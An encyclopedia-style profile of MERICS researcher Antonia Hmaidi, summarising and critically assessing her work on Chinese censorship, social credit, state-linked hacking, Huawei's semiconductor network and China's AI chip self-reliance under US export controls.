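# Antonia Hmaidi: career and published work on Chinese technology and semiconductors

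## Education, early posts and the move to MERICS

Antonia Hmaidi studies Chinese technology at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank in Berlin. Hmaidi writes mainly about semiconductors, hackers with ties to the Chinese state, and self-reliance, the Chinese government's aim of making key technologies at home so foreign governments cannot cut off supply. In June 2026, MERICS's staff list, *Experts*, gave Hmaidi's title as Head of Program (Co-lead), up from senior analyst in February.

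Hmaidi has a bachelor's degree in East Asian politics and economics from Ruhr University Bochum in Germany and Renmin University of China in Beijing. Hmaidi also has a master's degree in international relations from the Graduate Institute of International and Development Studies, in Geneva and New Delhi. The MERICS biography page, *Antonia Hmaidi*, gives no years for either degree. Hmaidi told an audience in 2018 that the studies had also included mathematics and a total of 19 months in China, most recently that July on a government scholarship.

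The biography lists four earlier jobs. Hmaidi was a project manager at the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private non-profit foundation in Gütersloh that runs its own policy projects. Hmaidi also worked at GIZ, the German government's company for development projects abroad, at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), which advises the German parliament and government on foreign policy, and as a journalist in Asia for unnamed outlets. A 2022 speaker page, Falling Walls' *Antonia Hmaidi*, places all four jobs before MERICS. Neither page includes the jobs' dates, their order or the titles of anything Hmaidi wrote in them, and the version on BST Europe, a Bertelsmann Stiftung website, lacks the same details.

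Hmaidi was also doing doctoral research by the end of 2016. A December 2018 conference programme lists Hmaidi as a PhD candidate in East Asian economics. The MERICS biography includes no doctorate.

### Two talks on censorship and social credit

Hmaidi presented some of that research in two talks at the Chaos Communication Congress, the yearly meeting of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. She used the name Toni for both.

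The first, *The Economic Consequences of Internet Censorship* (2016), came out of the thesis. Hmaidi had heard business people complain that censorship was holding China back, and had found almost no research on whether it did. Hmaidi sketched a model in which a government chooses a type of censorship and pays for it, while industries differ in "information intensity", a scale from zero (traditional farming) to one (internet companies). Censorship costs an industry more the higher its information intensity. Hmaidi said a garment factory can work from the same patterns for weeks, while a semiconductor factory needs a steady flow of new blueprints.

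In Hmaidi's model, broad, crude censorship did firms the most damage but was also the cheapest kind for a government to run, which gave governments an incentive to choose it. The exception was a large developing country, which could use narrowly targeted censorship as protectionism, keeping foreign rivals out while its own internet companies grew. Hmaidi thought that Baidu and Tencent would probably not exist without such censorship, though it would hamper them once they tried to expand abroad. Hmaidi called the model a first try and said that reliable data to test it were hard to find. At MERICS, Hmaidi returned to the Chinese internet in *Fragmenting Cyberspace* (2023), a report written with Kai von Carnap, Rebecca Arcesati and Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau.

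The second talk, on 27 December 2018, was about social credit. In 2014 the Chinese government had published a plan to have a Social Credit System in place by 2020. *Social Credit System and Privacy*, by Chen, Engelmann and Grossklags, describes how many people abroad came to picture it as mass surveillance that works out a "sincerity score" for every resident. Hmaidi argued that no single system existed, and so put "The" in quotation marks in the talk's title, *"The" Social Credit System* (2018). There were more than 70 pilot projects, and most of the students Hmaidi had asked at a Chinese university that summer had never heard of any of it. Mareike Ohlberg, another MERICS researcher, also described a policy framework with no single centralised system, in a talk summarised in *Beyond digital big brother*, from Germany's federal agency for civic education (bpb).

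Hmaidi had studied three social credit pilots. In Suining everyone started with 1,000 points, and the authorities published a list of deductions, such as 50 points for evading tax and 35 for selling fake goods. They dropped the scheme after Chinese state media and internet users attacked it as Orwellian. Rongcheng, whose scheme had won government awards, combined many sets of rules. The city deducted points for tax evasion, one neighbourhood awarded them for planting trees, and a taxi company had its own scale for drivers. Appointed scorekeepers passed the results upwards until each resident had a single score. Rongcheng had cameras that could recognise a jaywalker, but a written rule fixed the penalty. The third pilot, Sesame Credit, was a commercial product of the online retailer Alibaba and the only one of the three that used machine learning to set the score. Hmaidi had read Western reports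 of an all-seeing big-data system and was surprised to find long lists of rules and people informing on their neighbours.

Hmaidi built an agent-based model to estimate how such schemes would affect a whole society. This type of model simulates many individuals, each following simple rules, to study the combined effects of their behaviour. The simulated people could evade taxes, borrow and repay money, choose where to live, and obey or ignore traffic rules. Hmaidi took the probability of each behaviour from behavioural economics research and from surveys that friends had done with people living under the pilots.

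When local authorities in the simulation could write their own rules, they competed for residents, and people moved to places with fewer cameras. Central rules avoided that race to the bottom, but whoever wrote the catalogue could write it to suit their own families. People were also less likely to change their behaviour once they could lose points for something they had not done.

The most striking result came when Hmaidi let the simulated banks lend on the basis of a score that mixed credit history with good conduct. At first about 30 percent more people could borrow. But good conduct is a poor predictor of repayment, so bad loans piled up and the banks cut back. They then wrote off the losses and began lending freely again, and the cycle repeated. A recession that struck while bad loans were high could bring down many banks. Hmaidi thought the most likely remedy was a separate blacklist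 for people who had defaulted.

It is hard to say how far to trust these results. Hmaidi did not explain in the talk how the lending model was built, and held back the code until the owners of some proprietary data agreed to its release. The only check reported in the talk was a comparison with Rongcheng's published figures. In the simulation, 87 percent of people ended up within 10 percent of their starting score. The Rongcheng figures put about 85 percent of residents between 950 and 1,050, which is within 5 percent of the starting score of 1,000. Unless Hmaidi meant a band 10 percent wide in total, the match was looser than it sounded. The model could also reproduce the spread of scores in one city and still be wrong about banks.

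The description of the pilots has held up better than any number from the simulation. Hmaidi expected a decentralised system for sharing data, probably modelled on Rongcheng. China did not introduce a national score for individuals in 2020, and officials did not extend Rongcheng's points to the whole country. Scholars still study social credit as a patchwork. For example, the subtitle of Szwajnoch's 2025 dissertation, *Beyond Trust and Authoritarian Surveillance*, places it within "China's Fragmented Bureaucracy".

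Hmaidi thought the reality was still harmful. Face recognition worked worst on ethnic minorities such as the Uyghurs, whom police in Xinjiang were already stopping more often. People whose parents had never registered them because of the one-child policy had no identity number, so they could not have a score. Rongcheng residents could buy points by donating to causes linked to the Communist Party. Anyone who knew a person's identity number could buy a year of that person's hotel booking records for about 100 euros.

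### MERICS and the Chinese sanctions

Stiftung Mercator, a private foundation in Essen, set up MERICS in 2013 to do policy research on China and explain it to the public, and has remained its main funder. The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann was its director until 2018, according to his Wikipedia article. MERICS also offers memberships to organisations that want advice on China, and takes part in publicly backed research. A MERICS report on innovation (2025), whose acknowledgements include Hmaidi among other colleagues, came out of a project consortium under the German research ministry.

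In March 2021 the European Union imposed sanctions on Chinese officials over the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. China responded the same day with sanctions on ten Europeans and four organisations, including MERICS. The Chinese foreign ministry barred the ten people and their families from entering mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau, and restricted them and institutions linked to them from doing business with China.

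For a MERICS researcher, this rules out most fieldwork and makes contact riskier for Chinese colleagues. Hmaidi had done such fieldwork for the social credit talk, putting questions to students on a Chinese campus, government officials and people who worked for Alibaba. Researchers who cannot travel have to rely more on sources they can read from abroad, such as official documents, company records and technical data. Hmaidi already built models and analysed large datasets, which suited those conditions, and according to the biography, Hmaidi now leads the institute's data task force.

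MERICS has not published the date Hmaidi joined. The 2018 conference programme does not mention the institute, but by 2022 the speaker's page for Falling Walls, a science conference in Berlin, listed Hmaidi as an analyst in the MERICS Science, Technology and Innovation Program. Hmaidi's listed research subjects already included semiconductors and operating systems, along with hacking and disinformation.

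### How chips are made, and how the United States restricts them

To make a chip, engineers at a company such as Nvidia or Apple first use specialised software, most of it American, to lay out billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Many design companies own no factory, so they send the finished design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others, such as TSMC in Taiwan or SMIC in China. There, a lithography machine projects part of the pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Other machines then etch that pattern into the wafer or add new material. The foundry repeats this for dozens of layers.

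In the next step, packaging, a factory cuts the wafer into individual chips, tests them, and encloses each one in a case with electrical connections. Packaging used to get little attention, and Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *China's rise in semiconductors and Europe* (2021) still called it "a neglected process step". AI has made it far more important. Advanced packaging joins several pieces of silicon so closely that they work as one chip. Makers of AI chips use it to place a processor beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that supplies the processor with data quickly.

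A node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Its name is a length in nanometres (nm), or billionths of a metre, and a smaller number means a more advanced process. The figure once matched a real dimension on the chip but is now only a label. A foundry can fit more transistors into the same area at a smaller node, and each transistor uses less power.

Few companies can afford to make the most advanced chips. In BST Europe's *The Curious Case of Taiwan* (2022), Leon Mosbacher put the cost of a 5nm plant at about $20 billion, plus $1 billion a year to run it. Only TSMC and Samsung were then producing 5nm chips. The analog chips common in cars and industrial machines gain little from smaller nodes, and in 2020 nearly half of Europe's capacity was at 180nm or larger. Mosbacher also noted that engineers design a chip for one foundry's process, so a company that loses its foundry cannot simply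 take the same design to another.

That dependence gives much of their force to export controls, which are government rules that forbid the sale of certain goods or technology abroad or require a licence for it. Some American controls apply to a product regardless of the buyer, while the US Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports to the foreign organisations it names. A supplier needs a licence to send a listed organisation anything that falls under US export rules, and for many of these organisations the department normally refuses.

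The US Commerce Department added the Chinese telecoms company Huawei to its Entity List in May 2019. The listing had a large gap at first, because TSMC could keep making Huawei's most advanced chips in Taiwan. A year later the department extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American software or equipment. Practically every advanced foundry uses both, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. MERICS's *The rise of geoeconomics* points out that US restrictions can also stop European chip companies from selling to certain Chinese customers, because these companies depend on American software and designs.

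Huawei turned to domestic suppliers, and its chairman, Xu Zhijun, now credits the American restrictions with strengthening China's chip industry, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Huawei executive credits bans for accelerating domestic chip independence*.

In October 2022 the United States went beyond individual companies and restricted sales of advanced AI chips, and of the equipment to make advanced chips, to China as a whole. American officials had long been content to stay a couple of generations ahead, but now they wanted as large a lead as possible. *Tech War 2.0* (2025), published by the European Union's security research institute, EUISS, uses that phrase as a heading for its account of the shift.

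The policy is still unsettled. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, described a choice in December 2026 between bargaining with Beijing over the controls and enforcing them strictly on chips and computing power. They expected Washington to choose something in between.

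## State-affiliated hacking and Huawei's chip network, 2022–2024

In November 2023, MERICS published a report by Hmaidi on hackers who work for the Chinese state. A shorter policy brief on Huawei's role in China's chip industry followed in April 2024. Both cover people who take care to hide what they do, so the findings depend heavily on the quality of the evidence. Hmaidi's job title was analyst in the report and senior analyst in the brief.

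### Chinese hacking and the evidence for it

In *Here to stay*, Hmaidi (2023) argued that Chinese hacking follows the government's strategic goals and is a lasting risk to Europe's prosperity. The main difficulty was attribution, or establishing who carried out a cyberattack and whether a state was behind it. Attackers hide their location, and even an attack from China may have nothing to do with the government. China has about a quarter of the world's internet users, and many of its servers have little or no protection.

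Hmaidi used the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a database compiled by an independent research consortium, for an overview. Details of individual cases came from cybersecurity firms such as Mandiant and from Thai and German public catalogues of hacking groups. Hmaidi included an attack only if several security firms had attributed it, or if a democratic government had attributed it and explained why.

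Hmaidi's table of 20 leading groups links eleven to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, or to its proxies, and two to the army. Two more are "hacktivists", who hack for political causes, and the affiliation of the other five is unknown. The table lists RedEcho both as a separate group and as another name for the group Mustang Panda.

The report attributes 240 attacks to China and 158 to Russia for 2005–2023, although one of its charts starts the same count in 2000. The Chinese attacks had 1,120 recorded victims and the Russian ones 605. Between 2005 and 2021, more than 78 percent of Chinese attacks aimed to steal data, compared with 60 percent of Russian ones. More than 30 percent of Russian attacks caused some disruption. North Korean hackers mostly sought money.

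These figures cover only attacks that somebody noticed, investigated and made public. Hmaidi acknowledged that they probably undercount attacks by democracies, including the United States. They therefore support the comparison with Russia better than they support the claim, in one chart's title, that China is "the most important source of cyber attacks in the world". The comparison with Russia is still uneven, because a disruptive attack is easier to notice than a quiet theft. Bund (2025), in *Hand and Glove*, found that operations linked to any state made up only 29 percent of those in EuRepoC.

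Hmaidi's most important argument was that the Ministry of State Security had taken over much of China's state hacking from the People's Liberation Army. Until about 2015 most Chinese state hackers worked in army units, so Beijing could not plausibly deny involvement when the United States indicted some of them. In 2015 Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that their countries would not hack for commercial gain. Chinese attacks fell for a while, but the army was reorganising its cyber units at the same time, and Hmaidi could not tell how much of the drop was due to the agreement. Attacks rose again from 2016. By then the ministry was working through contractors, front companies and universities, while the army concentrated on preparing for combat.

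Later evidence supports this account. Bund describes the same division of labour, with more than 100 companies now in the ministry's network of contractors. A further army reform in April 2024 created a Cyberspace Force directly under the Central Military Commission, China's top military command. Bund belongs to the consortium that runs EuRepoC, so Bund's account is not a fully independent check. Leaked company files provide a better check. According to *Cyber menu 2025*, a review by Estonia's cybersecurity authority (RIA), more than 12,000 classified documents leaked from the Chinese software company Knowsec in November 2025 and revealed how it had compromised over 80 targets.

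It is less clear how firmly the state controls these contractors. Hmaidi wrote that the government "now has a firm grip on Chinese hackers", but also that the ministry might have less control over some groups than it would like. One prolific group, APT41, spied for the state and apparently also hacked for its own profit. Chinese hackers usually stole data during working hours and targeted cryptocurrency after 6 pm, which suggested that the cryptocurrency was a private sideline. Bund describes another case that points to weak control, in which a researcher at the contractor Sichuan Silence tried to cover up a series of break-ins with ransomware in April 2020. The US Treasury later concluded that the ransomware could have made an energy company's oil rigs malfunction.

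Chinese hackers are also unusually patient, in Hmaidi's account. One army unit kept access to a network for 365 days on average, and for up to five years. Attacks tended to come just before official visits or during merger talks, and they hit industries that China's Five-Year Plans prioritize. Hmaidi treated this pattern as further evidence that the hackers worked for the state, despite having warned in the methods section that a match with a government's goals is the weakest basis for attribution. The warning was sound, because the plans cover so much of high technology that it would be hard to find a valuable target outside them.

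Long-term access could also be useful for sabotage. Hmaidi wrote that China had not yet carried out disruptive attacks but was building the ability to, and might use it in a conflict over Taiwan. In the data, 28 percent of Chinese attacks had targeted critical infrastructure, almost the same share as for Russia. China had also set up test sites where hackers could practise disruption.

Official findings since then support the forecast about capability. In 2024 US authorities accused Chinese groups of infiltrating various networks. According to RIA, the suspected aim was to be able to disable critical infrastructure when China chose, and more such reports followed in 2025. Bund believes that planning such operations is part of the new Cyberspace Force's job. Neither source records a case in which the Chinese state shut anything down. Stealing a power company's files and cutting the power require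 much the same access at first, so the intrusions alone do not establish what China intends.

Hmaidi's recommendations were mostly about where Europe should spend limited resources. Hmaidi argued that governments should decide which technologies matter most, identify likely targets from Beijing's priorities, and give those organisations extra training and money. Governments should also tighten security around official visits and before mergers with Chinese companies, study the Chinese hacking scene, including school curricula and job adverts, and share intelligence on attacks. Companies, Hmaidi argued, would report attacks only if they trusted governments not to exploit the weaknesses disclosed. Hmaidi discussed the report with Johannes Heller-John in the MERICS podcast *Chinese hacking activities, with Antonia Hmaidi*.

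### Huawei and the national team

China can get around foreign restrictions on technology by stealing it or by building it at home. In *Huawei is Quietly Dominating China's Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), Hmaidi argued that Huawei had become the leader of China's national team in semiconductors, the group of Chinese companies and institutes that the government charges with building a complete domestic supply chain. Hmaidi first presented the analysis at a conference in Berlin on 5–6 September 2023. The published version, in a series by MERICS and the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, includes much evidence that emerged after the conference.

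China was far from self-reliance in chips when this effort began. According to the brief, the government's Made in China 2025 plan aimed for the country to make 40 percent of the chips it used by 2020, and officials raised the target to 58 percent in 2019, but China reached only 16 percent in 2020. Hmaidi cited a news article for the targets but gave no source for the 16 percent and did not explain whether it included foreign-owned factories. If it did, Chinese companies' own share was even smaller, because Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC all make chips in China. In 2024, China's chip imports were still worth twice its chip exports, according to MERICS's *Semiconductors*.

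Hmaidi traced Huawei's role to the Entity List, which pushed Huawei towards domestic suppliers earlier than most other Chinese technology companies. MERICS's *Profile* attributes the listing to violations of US sanctions on Iran. In November 2026 a US jury found Huawei guilty of bank fraud and conspiracy to steal trade secrets, according to PBS News' *U.S. jury finds Chinese tech giant Huawei guilty of conspiracy* (2026).

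Huawei also had state support. In the 4G era the government had licensed only a Chinese network standard that European suppliers did not offer, which left the home market to Huawei and its Chinese rivals. Hmaidi cited reports that the central government and Shenzhen, Huawei's home city, had given the company about 215 billion yuan ($30 billion) since 2021 to build chip factories or help others build them. A fund backed by the Shenzhen government had also invested in three chipmakers and other suppliers in Huawei's network.

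That sum is very large compared with what the whole industry has received from the China Integrated Circuit Investment Fund (the "Big Fund"), which the central government set up in 2014. MERICS puts the Big Fund's total at more than 686 billion yuan (€87.5 billion). The timeline on the same page lists 2 trillion yuan for the second round, in 2019, and 3.4 trillion for the third, in May 2024. Both figures are ten times too high, because the total and the euro amounts listed beside them match rounds of about 200 billion and 340 billion yuan.

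Huawei also invested its own money through Hubble, an investment arm it set up in 2019. Hubble invested in 28 semiconductor-related companies in 2021 alone, and MERICS has since counted 97 companies in Hubble's portfolio.

The brief's most contentious claim, which Hmaidi took from press reports, was that Huawei was building or supporting five chip factories under the names of other companies, such as Fujian Jinhua. US officials later came to a similar view. In December 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) restricted sales to ten Chinese companies because they posed a "significant risk" of helping Huawei make advanced chips. They included the chipmakers SwaySure and Si'En and the toolmaker SiCarrier. The bureau did not state that Huawei owned any of the ten. It also put Fujian Jinhua under stricter rules, according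 to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

Several people in the industry told reporters for Nikkei Asia's *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess* that Huawei had sent teams of experienced engineers to its partners, where they sat in on technical meetings and helped solve production problems. Si'En, which had made much simpler chips, was running test production at 14nm after two years of this help.

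Ownership of the plants in Huawei's alleged chip network is still in dispute. According to heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*, the Financial Times reported in May 2025 that Huawei had opened its own first chip plant, in Guanlan, near Shenzhen, next to plants run by SiCarrier and SwaySure. Sources told DIGITIMES that the plant more likely belonged to another company, SWX. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) reported that the alleged network had grown to 11 factories by July 2026 and that Huawei denied it existed.

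### Tools, software and instruction sets

A chip factory also needs lithography machines. ASML in the Netherlands leads that market and is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines used for the most advanced chips, which it has never been able to sell to China. In 2003, Chinese officials assigned a Shanghai company, SMEE, to catch up, but twenty years later its machines could still only make chips at 90nm.

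Hmaidi saw signs that Huawei was taking over as coordinator. Huawei had registered a patent for an EUV light source, Hubble had invested in a maker of light sources, and Huawei had close ties to SiCarrier, which, according to TrendForce, began in a Huawei laboratory. Later events fit this reading. In September 2025, SMIC was testing a Chinese lithography machine for 7nm chips from Yuliangsheng, one of the ten companies on the American list. MERICS cautions that years can pass between such a test and volume production.

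Huawei also wanted to replace Western chip-design software. In March 2023 it announced that it would work with Chinese companies on tools for designing 14nm chips.

A processor's instruction set is the set of commands it understands. In one place, the brief mistakenly calls it software for producing chips. Programs compiled for one instruction set do not normally run on another, so chip designers tend to stay with those that already have plenty of software. Intel owns the rights to x86, which most desktop and laptop computers use, and the British company Arm owns the one in most phones. Arm has to follow US export controls. Hmaidi wrote that Arm cut off Huawei in 2018, which must be too early, since the US added Huawei to its Entity List in May 2019.

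China's alternative is RISC-V, an open instruction set that American researchers developed and anyone can use. The foundation behind it moved to Switzerland in 2019, after Chinese members had joined, to avoid US sanctions. The Chinese government reportedly asked Alibaba and Tencent to develop RISC-V further. Hmaidi noted that it was not yet mature enough for some uses, particularly AI, and that Chinese companies still chose Arm when they could.

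### The Mate 60 Pro

Hmaidi's main example of Huawei's progress was the Mate 60 Pro, a phone released in September 2023 with a 5G-capable processor, the Kirin 9000S, that US restrictions should have kept Huawei from obtaining. Huawei's design arm, HiSilicon, based the chip on a server processor it had originally planned for TSMC to make. HiSilicon also designed the graphics processor and the 5G modem, and SMIC reportedly made the chip with a 7nm-class process. Other parts also came from Chinese companies, many of which had received money from Hubble. The memory was South Korean and came from a stockpile.

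TechInsights, which takes electronic products apart to analyse them, confirmed much of this. It found that the processor was more advanced than SMIC's 14nm chips but had larger features than 5nm chips, and concluded that SMIC had made it at 7nm. TechInsights' *Deep Dive Teardown of the Huawei Mate 60 BRA-AL00 Smartphone* identified the memory in the closely related Mate 60 as SK Hynix's. Its analysts did not recognise the makers of quite a few other parts, but believed that most or all were Chinese. A teardown cannot show when Huawei bought the memory, so the stockpile remains an inference. iFixit's *Huawei's Kirin 9010 Is a Reality Check for China's Semiconductor Ambitions* reported that Huawei's next flagship phone, the Pura 70 Pro, also contained SK Hynix memory.

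Hmaidi described the processor as designed and manufactured domestically. SMIC, a Chinese company, did make it in China, but using American chipmaking equipment, as Fortune (2024) reported a month before the brief came out.

The brief left open whether SMIC or Huawei owned the factory, though some evidence for SMIC was already public. In February 2024, The Japan Times (2024) published a report that Washington had cut off supplies to SMIC South, the company's most advanced plant, in response to the Mate 60 Pro chip. Hmaidi did not cite the report, which relied on anonymous sources and does not prove where the chip came from.

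SMIC has improved its process since then. The Kirin 9030, in a Huawei phone from late 2025, is made with a newer version that is approaching 5nm without EUV machines, according to TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025). Huawei has great influence over its suppliers but still depends on SMIC for its best phone chips, which is a reason to be cautious about the word "dominating" in the brief's title.

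### Why companies hide their progress

Huawei left the Mate 60 Pro out of a product showcase soon after the phone's launch and did not advertise it as a 5G phone, while commentators in China celebrated it. Hmaidi saw a paradox in which a company on a national team gets subsidies at home but may end up on the Entity List if foreign governments find out. The controls therefore give companies a reason to conceal what they can make and whom they work with. This makes it harder for foreign governments to judge whether the controls are working, since an apparent lack of progress in China could also mean that companies are hiding it.

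Hmaidi thought this also undermined the American "small yard, high fence" policy of strict controls on a few technologies and open trade in the rest. A European supplier cannot follow the policy if it does not know whether its customer is working for Huawei or the Chinese army.

Once Huawei put the phone on sale, TechInsights needed only about a day to identify the process used to make its chip. Costs and yield, the share of chips from each wafer that work, are much harder to determine from outside. Martijn Rasser, of the data company Datenna, told Nikkei Asia that the controls were "quite effective" because Huawei's yields were too low to be economical. In the same article, Hmaidi agreed that China's workarounds were uneconomical but thought they were good enough for now, and pointed out that Chinese chip companies "don't need to be profitable". If the state keeps paying, low yields will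 limit Huawei's chip supply but won't end it.

The same secrecy made the brief hard to research. About two-thirds of its 63 endnotes cite newspapers, news agencies and trade websites, and three cite the same Bloomberg investigation from December 2023. That investigation is the main source for the claim that top central government officials directly ordered Huawei to lead the national team in chip manufacturing. The later US listings and the accounts of Huawei's engineers at other companies support Hmaidi's description of the network but do not confirm the order or the $30 billion.

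## China's AI chips and US export controls, 2025

SMIC makes AI chips for Huawei as well as phone processors. Hmaidi's main publication of 2025, *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* (Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi 2025), examined how close China had come to producing everything it needs for AI at home. Wendy Chang, Rebecca Arcesati and Hmaidi are jointly credited with the whole report. It appeared in July as part of the China Tech Observatory, a three-year MERICS project with funding from the German research ministry. Hmaidi was leading the project in 2024, according to the description of MERICS's German-language podcast *China strebt nach Unabhängigkeit in kritischen Technologien, mit Antonia Hmaidi*. Chang and Hmaidi discussed the report with Johannes Heller-John in the MERICS podcast *China aims for self-reliance in AI, with Wendy Chang and Antonia Hmaidi*.

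The Chinese government's emphasis on self-reliance in AI is fairly recent. Official documents used to call for international cooperation too, but in April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, that China needed an "independent and controllable" system of AI hardware and software. Chang and colleagues linked the change to US export controls, which had strengthened Beijing's belief that depending on American technology was a security risk. They also wrote that "some" people see the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses humans, as a new race for the atomic bomb, won by whoever gets there first. They did not endorse that view, and their findings do not depend on it.

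### Three layers

The report treats AI as a stack of three layers. The bottom layer is the chips that do the computing. The middle layer is machine learning frameworks, which are collections of ready-made code that developers use to design and train models. The top layer is the models, chiefly large language models (LLMs), and the applications that companies build with them.

Chang and colleagues found that state support is heaviest for chips and lightest for models. Chip factories need enormous investment, which explains the hundreds of billions of yuan in the Big Fund. Foreign governments can also cut off both chips and the machines that make them. Beijing has left frameworks largely to big technology companies, mainly Baidu and Huawei. Model developers get less direct help, though some local governments give startups vouchers that typically cover 20 to 50 percent of their computing costs.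 Shenzhen, the most generous, spends up to 500 million yuan a year on them.

These figures probably overstate the contrast. Chang and colleagues also described a 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) AI investment fund from January 2025 and a state programme to build data centres across the country, both of which can help model developers. China also blocked the leading Western chatbots soon after their release, which kept Chinese companies' strongest competitors out of the home market.

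In the middle layer, most Chinese developers preferred PyTorch and TensorFlow, which American companies created and released as open-source software. Washington would find it hard to withhold code that anyone can already download. Huawei released its own framework, MindSpore, as open source in 2020. When Chang and colleagues searched Gitee, a Chinese code-sharing website, in April 2025, they got 684 results for MindSpore and more than 10,000 for each of the American frameworks. Search results are a crude measure of use, but if anything they should have favoured MindSpore, because Huawei develops it on Gitee. Huawei was also hedging by joining the PyTorch Foundation in 2023 and adding support for its own chips to both American frameworks.

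China came closest to the United States in AI models. In March 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 ranked sixth on Chatbot Arena, where volunteers choose the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers, and four other Chinese models made the top 20. Developers have long since replaced all of these models. The report's explanation, which has held up better than the ranking, is that Chinese companies could learn from published research and build on open-weight models, whose developers release the numbers learned in training. Meta's LLaMA was an important early example.

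### From design to software: the Ascend 910C

Huawei's Ascend 910C shows how much harder the lowest layer is. It descends from the Ascend 910, an AI server chip that Huawei designed in 2018 and TSMC manufactured. After US restrictions cut Huawei off from TSMC, it redesigned the chip for SMIC in 2022 as the 910B. Huawei is good at this kind of work, but Chinese designers still depended on Western design software and on technology from Arm. The 910B outperformed the original but had fewer cores (the units that do the calculations) on a larger die (piece of silicon), a possible sign of manufacturing problems.

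Manufacturing was a tighter bottleneck. SMIC was the only Chinese company that could make 7nm chips, so Huawei had to compete with other designers, such as Cambricon, for its production lines. Chang and colleagues wrote that Huawei had access to up to 70 percent of SMIC's capacity, presumably meaning its advanced capacity, since SMIC mostly makes older kinds of chip. They took this figure from Hmaidi's 2024 brief on Huawei, so it was more than a year old and not an independent estimate. They also mentioned "credible rumors" that Huawei had evaded the controls to obtain chips from TSMC. If the rumors were true, SMIC's production was probably smaller or worse than it appeared.

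The processor also needs HBM, because an LLM constantly moves large amounts of data in and out of memory. Chinese companies could not yet supply it. Huawei had reportedly stockpiled South Korean memory before the controls took effect, but that supply would run out. Huawei was also working with Tongfu Microelectronics, which had announced trial production of HBM2, three versions older than the HBM3e in Nvidia's H200 chip, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. The report calls Tongfu a memory chipmaker in one place, but its own diagram correctly lists Tongfu under packaging, which means that Tongfu can stack memory chips but another company has to make them.

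Huawei could not get a single die as powerful as it wanted, so it packaged two 910B dies together to make the 910C. The 910C is faster than the 910B, but each one uses two dies that SMIC could make only in limited numbers. It also needs advanced packaging. China led the world in assembling and testing chips for other companies, but its factories mostly did simpler work and were still adapting. Xingsen was one of the companies building up advanced packaging with Huawei's support.

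A finished 910C is still of little use without good software. Nvidia's CUDA is a programming platform that lets developers move code easily between Nvidia chips and provides ready solutions to many common problems. Developers had written most AI models with CUDA, so switching to another company's chips was expensive. Moore Threads, a smaller Chinese chip designer, offered a translation layer that let developers keep their CUDA code, but the company had to adapt it to every Nvidia update, and it would always lose some efficiency.

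Huawei built CANN as its own alternative to Nvidia's CUDA software. Chang and colleagues wrote that Huawei's chips often crashed at random and did not recover, and that developers hesitated to move their models to CANN. Because of changes to CANN, a model running on the 910B could also need a lot of rewriting for a later Ascend chip. The evidence for the crashes was a 2024 Financial Times article, and Huawei may have fixed some of the faults since.

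These weaknesses matter most in training, when thousands of chips may have to work together for weeks. Nvidia's chips were much easier to connect. In its specifications, the 910B roughly matched Nvidia's A100, which launched in 2020 (the report's date is 2019). DeepSeek considered even the 910C inadequate for training. CFR cites a more favourable estimate by DeepSeek researchers that the 910C reached 60 percent of the performance of Nvidia's H100 when running a trained model.

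Huawei could make up some of the difference by using more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 system rivalled a comparable Nvidia machine but needed far more chips and electricity. China has plenty of cheap electricity, but the extra chips were a bigger problem because they had to come from the same few production lines at SMIC.

Chang and colleagues concluded that China still relied on foreign AI chips. They wrote that in 2024 Nvidia sold more than 1 million H20 chips in China, while Huawei sold only 200,000 AI chips despite charging less. The H20 is a weaker model that Nvidia designed to comply with US limits. In the web version of the report, MERICS cites a Reuters article from 24 May 2024 for this comparison. That is too early for full-year sales, so at least those totals need another source. The five-to-one ratio fits the evidence on production, but the exact figures are less certain than the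 report implies.

### Washington changes course

American policy changed several times in 2025, and Hmaidi's commentary followed it closely. In February, Hmaidi and Chang analysed the AI diffusion framework, a set of rules from the last days of the Biden administration, in *US swings boldly to block China's AI progress*. The framework sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners could buy American AI chips freely, about 120 countries had quotas, and China and Russia could not buy the advanced chips.

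Hmaidi and Chang saw the quotas as a response to the failures of earlier controls. Chinese companies had bought chips through firms not on the Entity List or through third countries, and had rented computing power from foreign cloud services. A country with a limited supply would have less reason to resell chips to China. The framework would also have required American cloud companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

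They also expected the rules to cause trouble among allies. The rules put ten of the 27 EU countries in the top tier, so a cloud company with customers in Austria might build its data centre in Germany, where it would not need a permit. They wrote that few governments accepted Washington's claim to lead the world in AI, but that other countries would have to follow American rules until China or someone else could export high-end AI chips.

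Donald Trump's administration repealed the framework that May, as the July report noted. Hmaidi and Chang had thought he would probably keep it because it suited his "America first" policy.

In April the administration had also begun to require licences for the H20, intending to refuse them. Chang and colleagues expected this to hinder China's AI industry, but in July, the month they published, Washington said it would let sales resume. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia asks Chinese customers to confirm updated order quantities*, Nvidia already had 600,000 to 700,000 H20 chips in stock and ordered another 300,000 from TSMC. In August Trump agreed to let Nvidia and its competitor AMD sell AI chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Fortune (2025) pointed out that this made the controls look like something to bargain with. EUISS attributes the American retreat to China's restrictions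 on exports of critical minerals.

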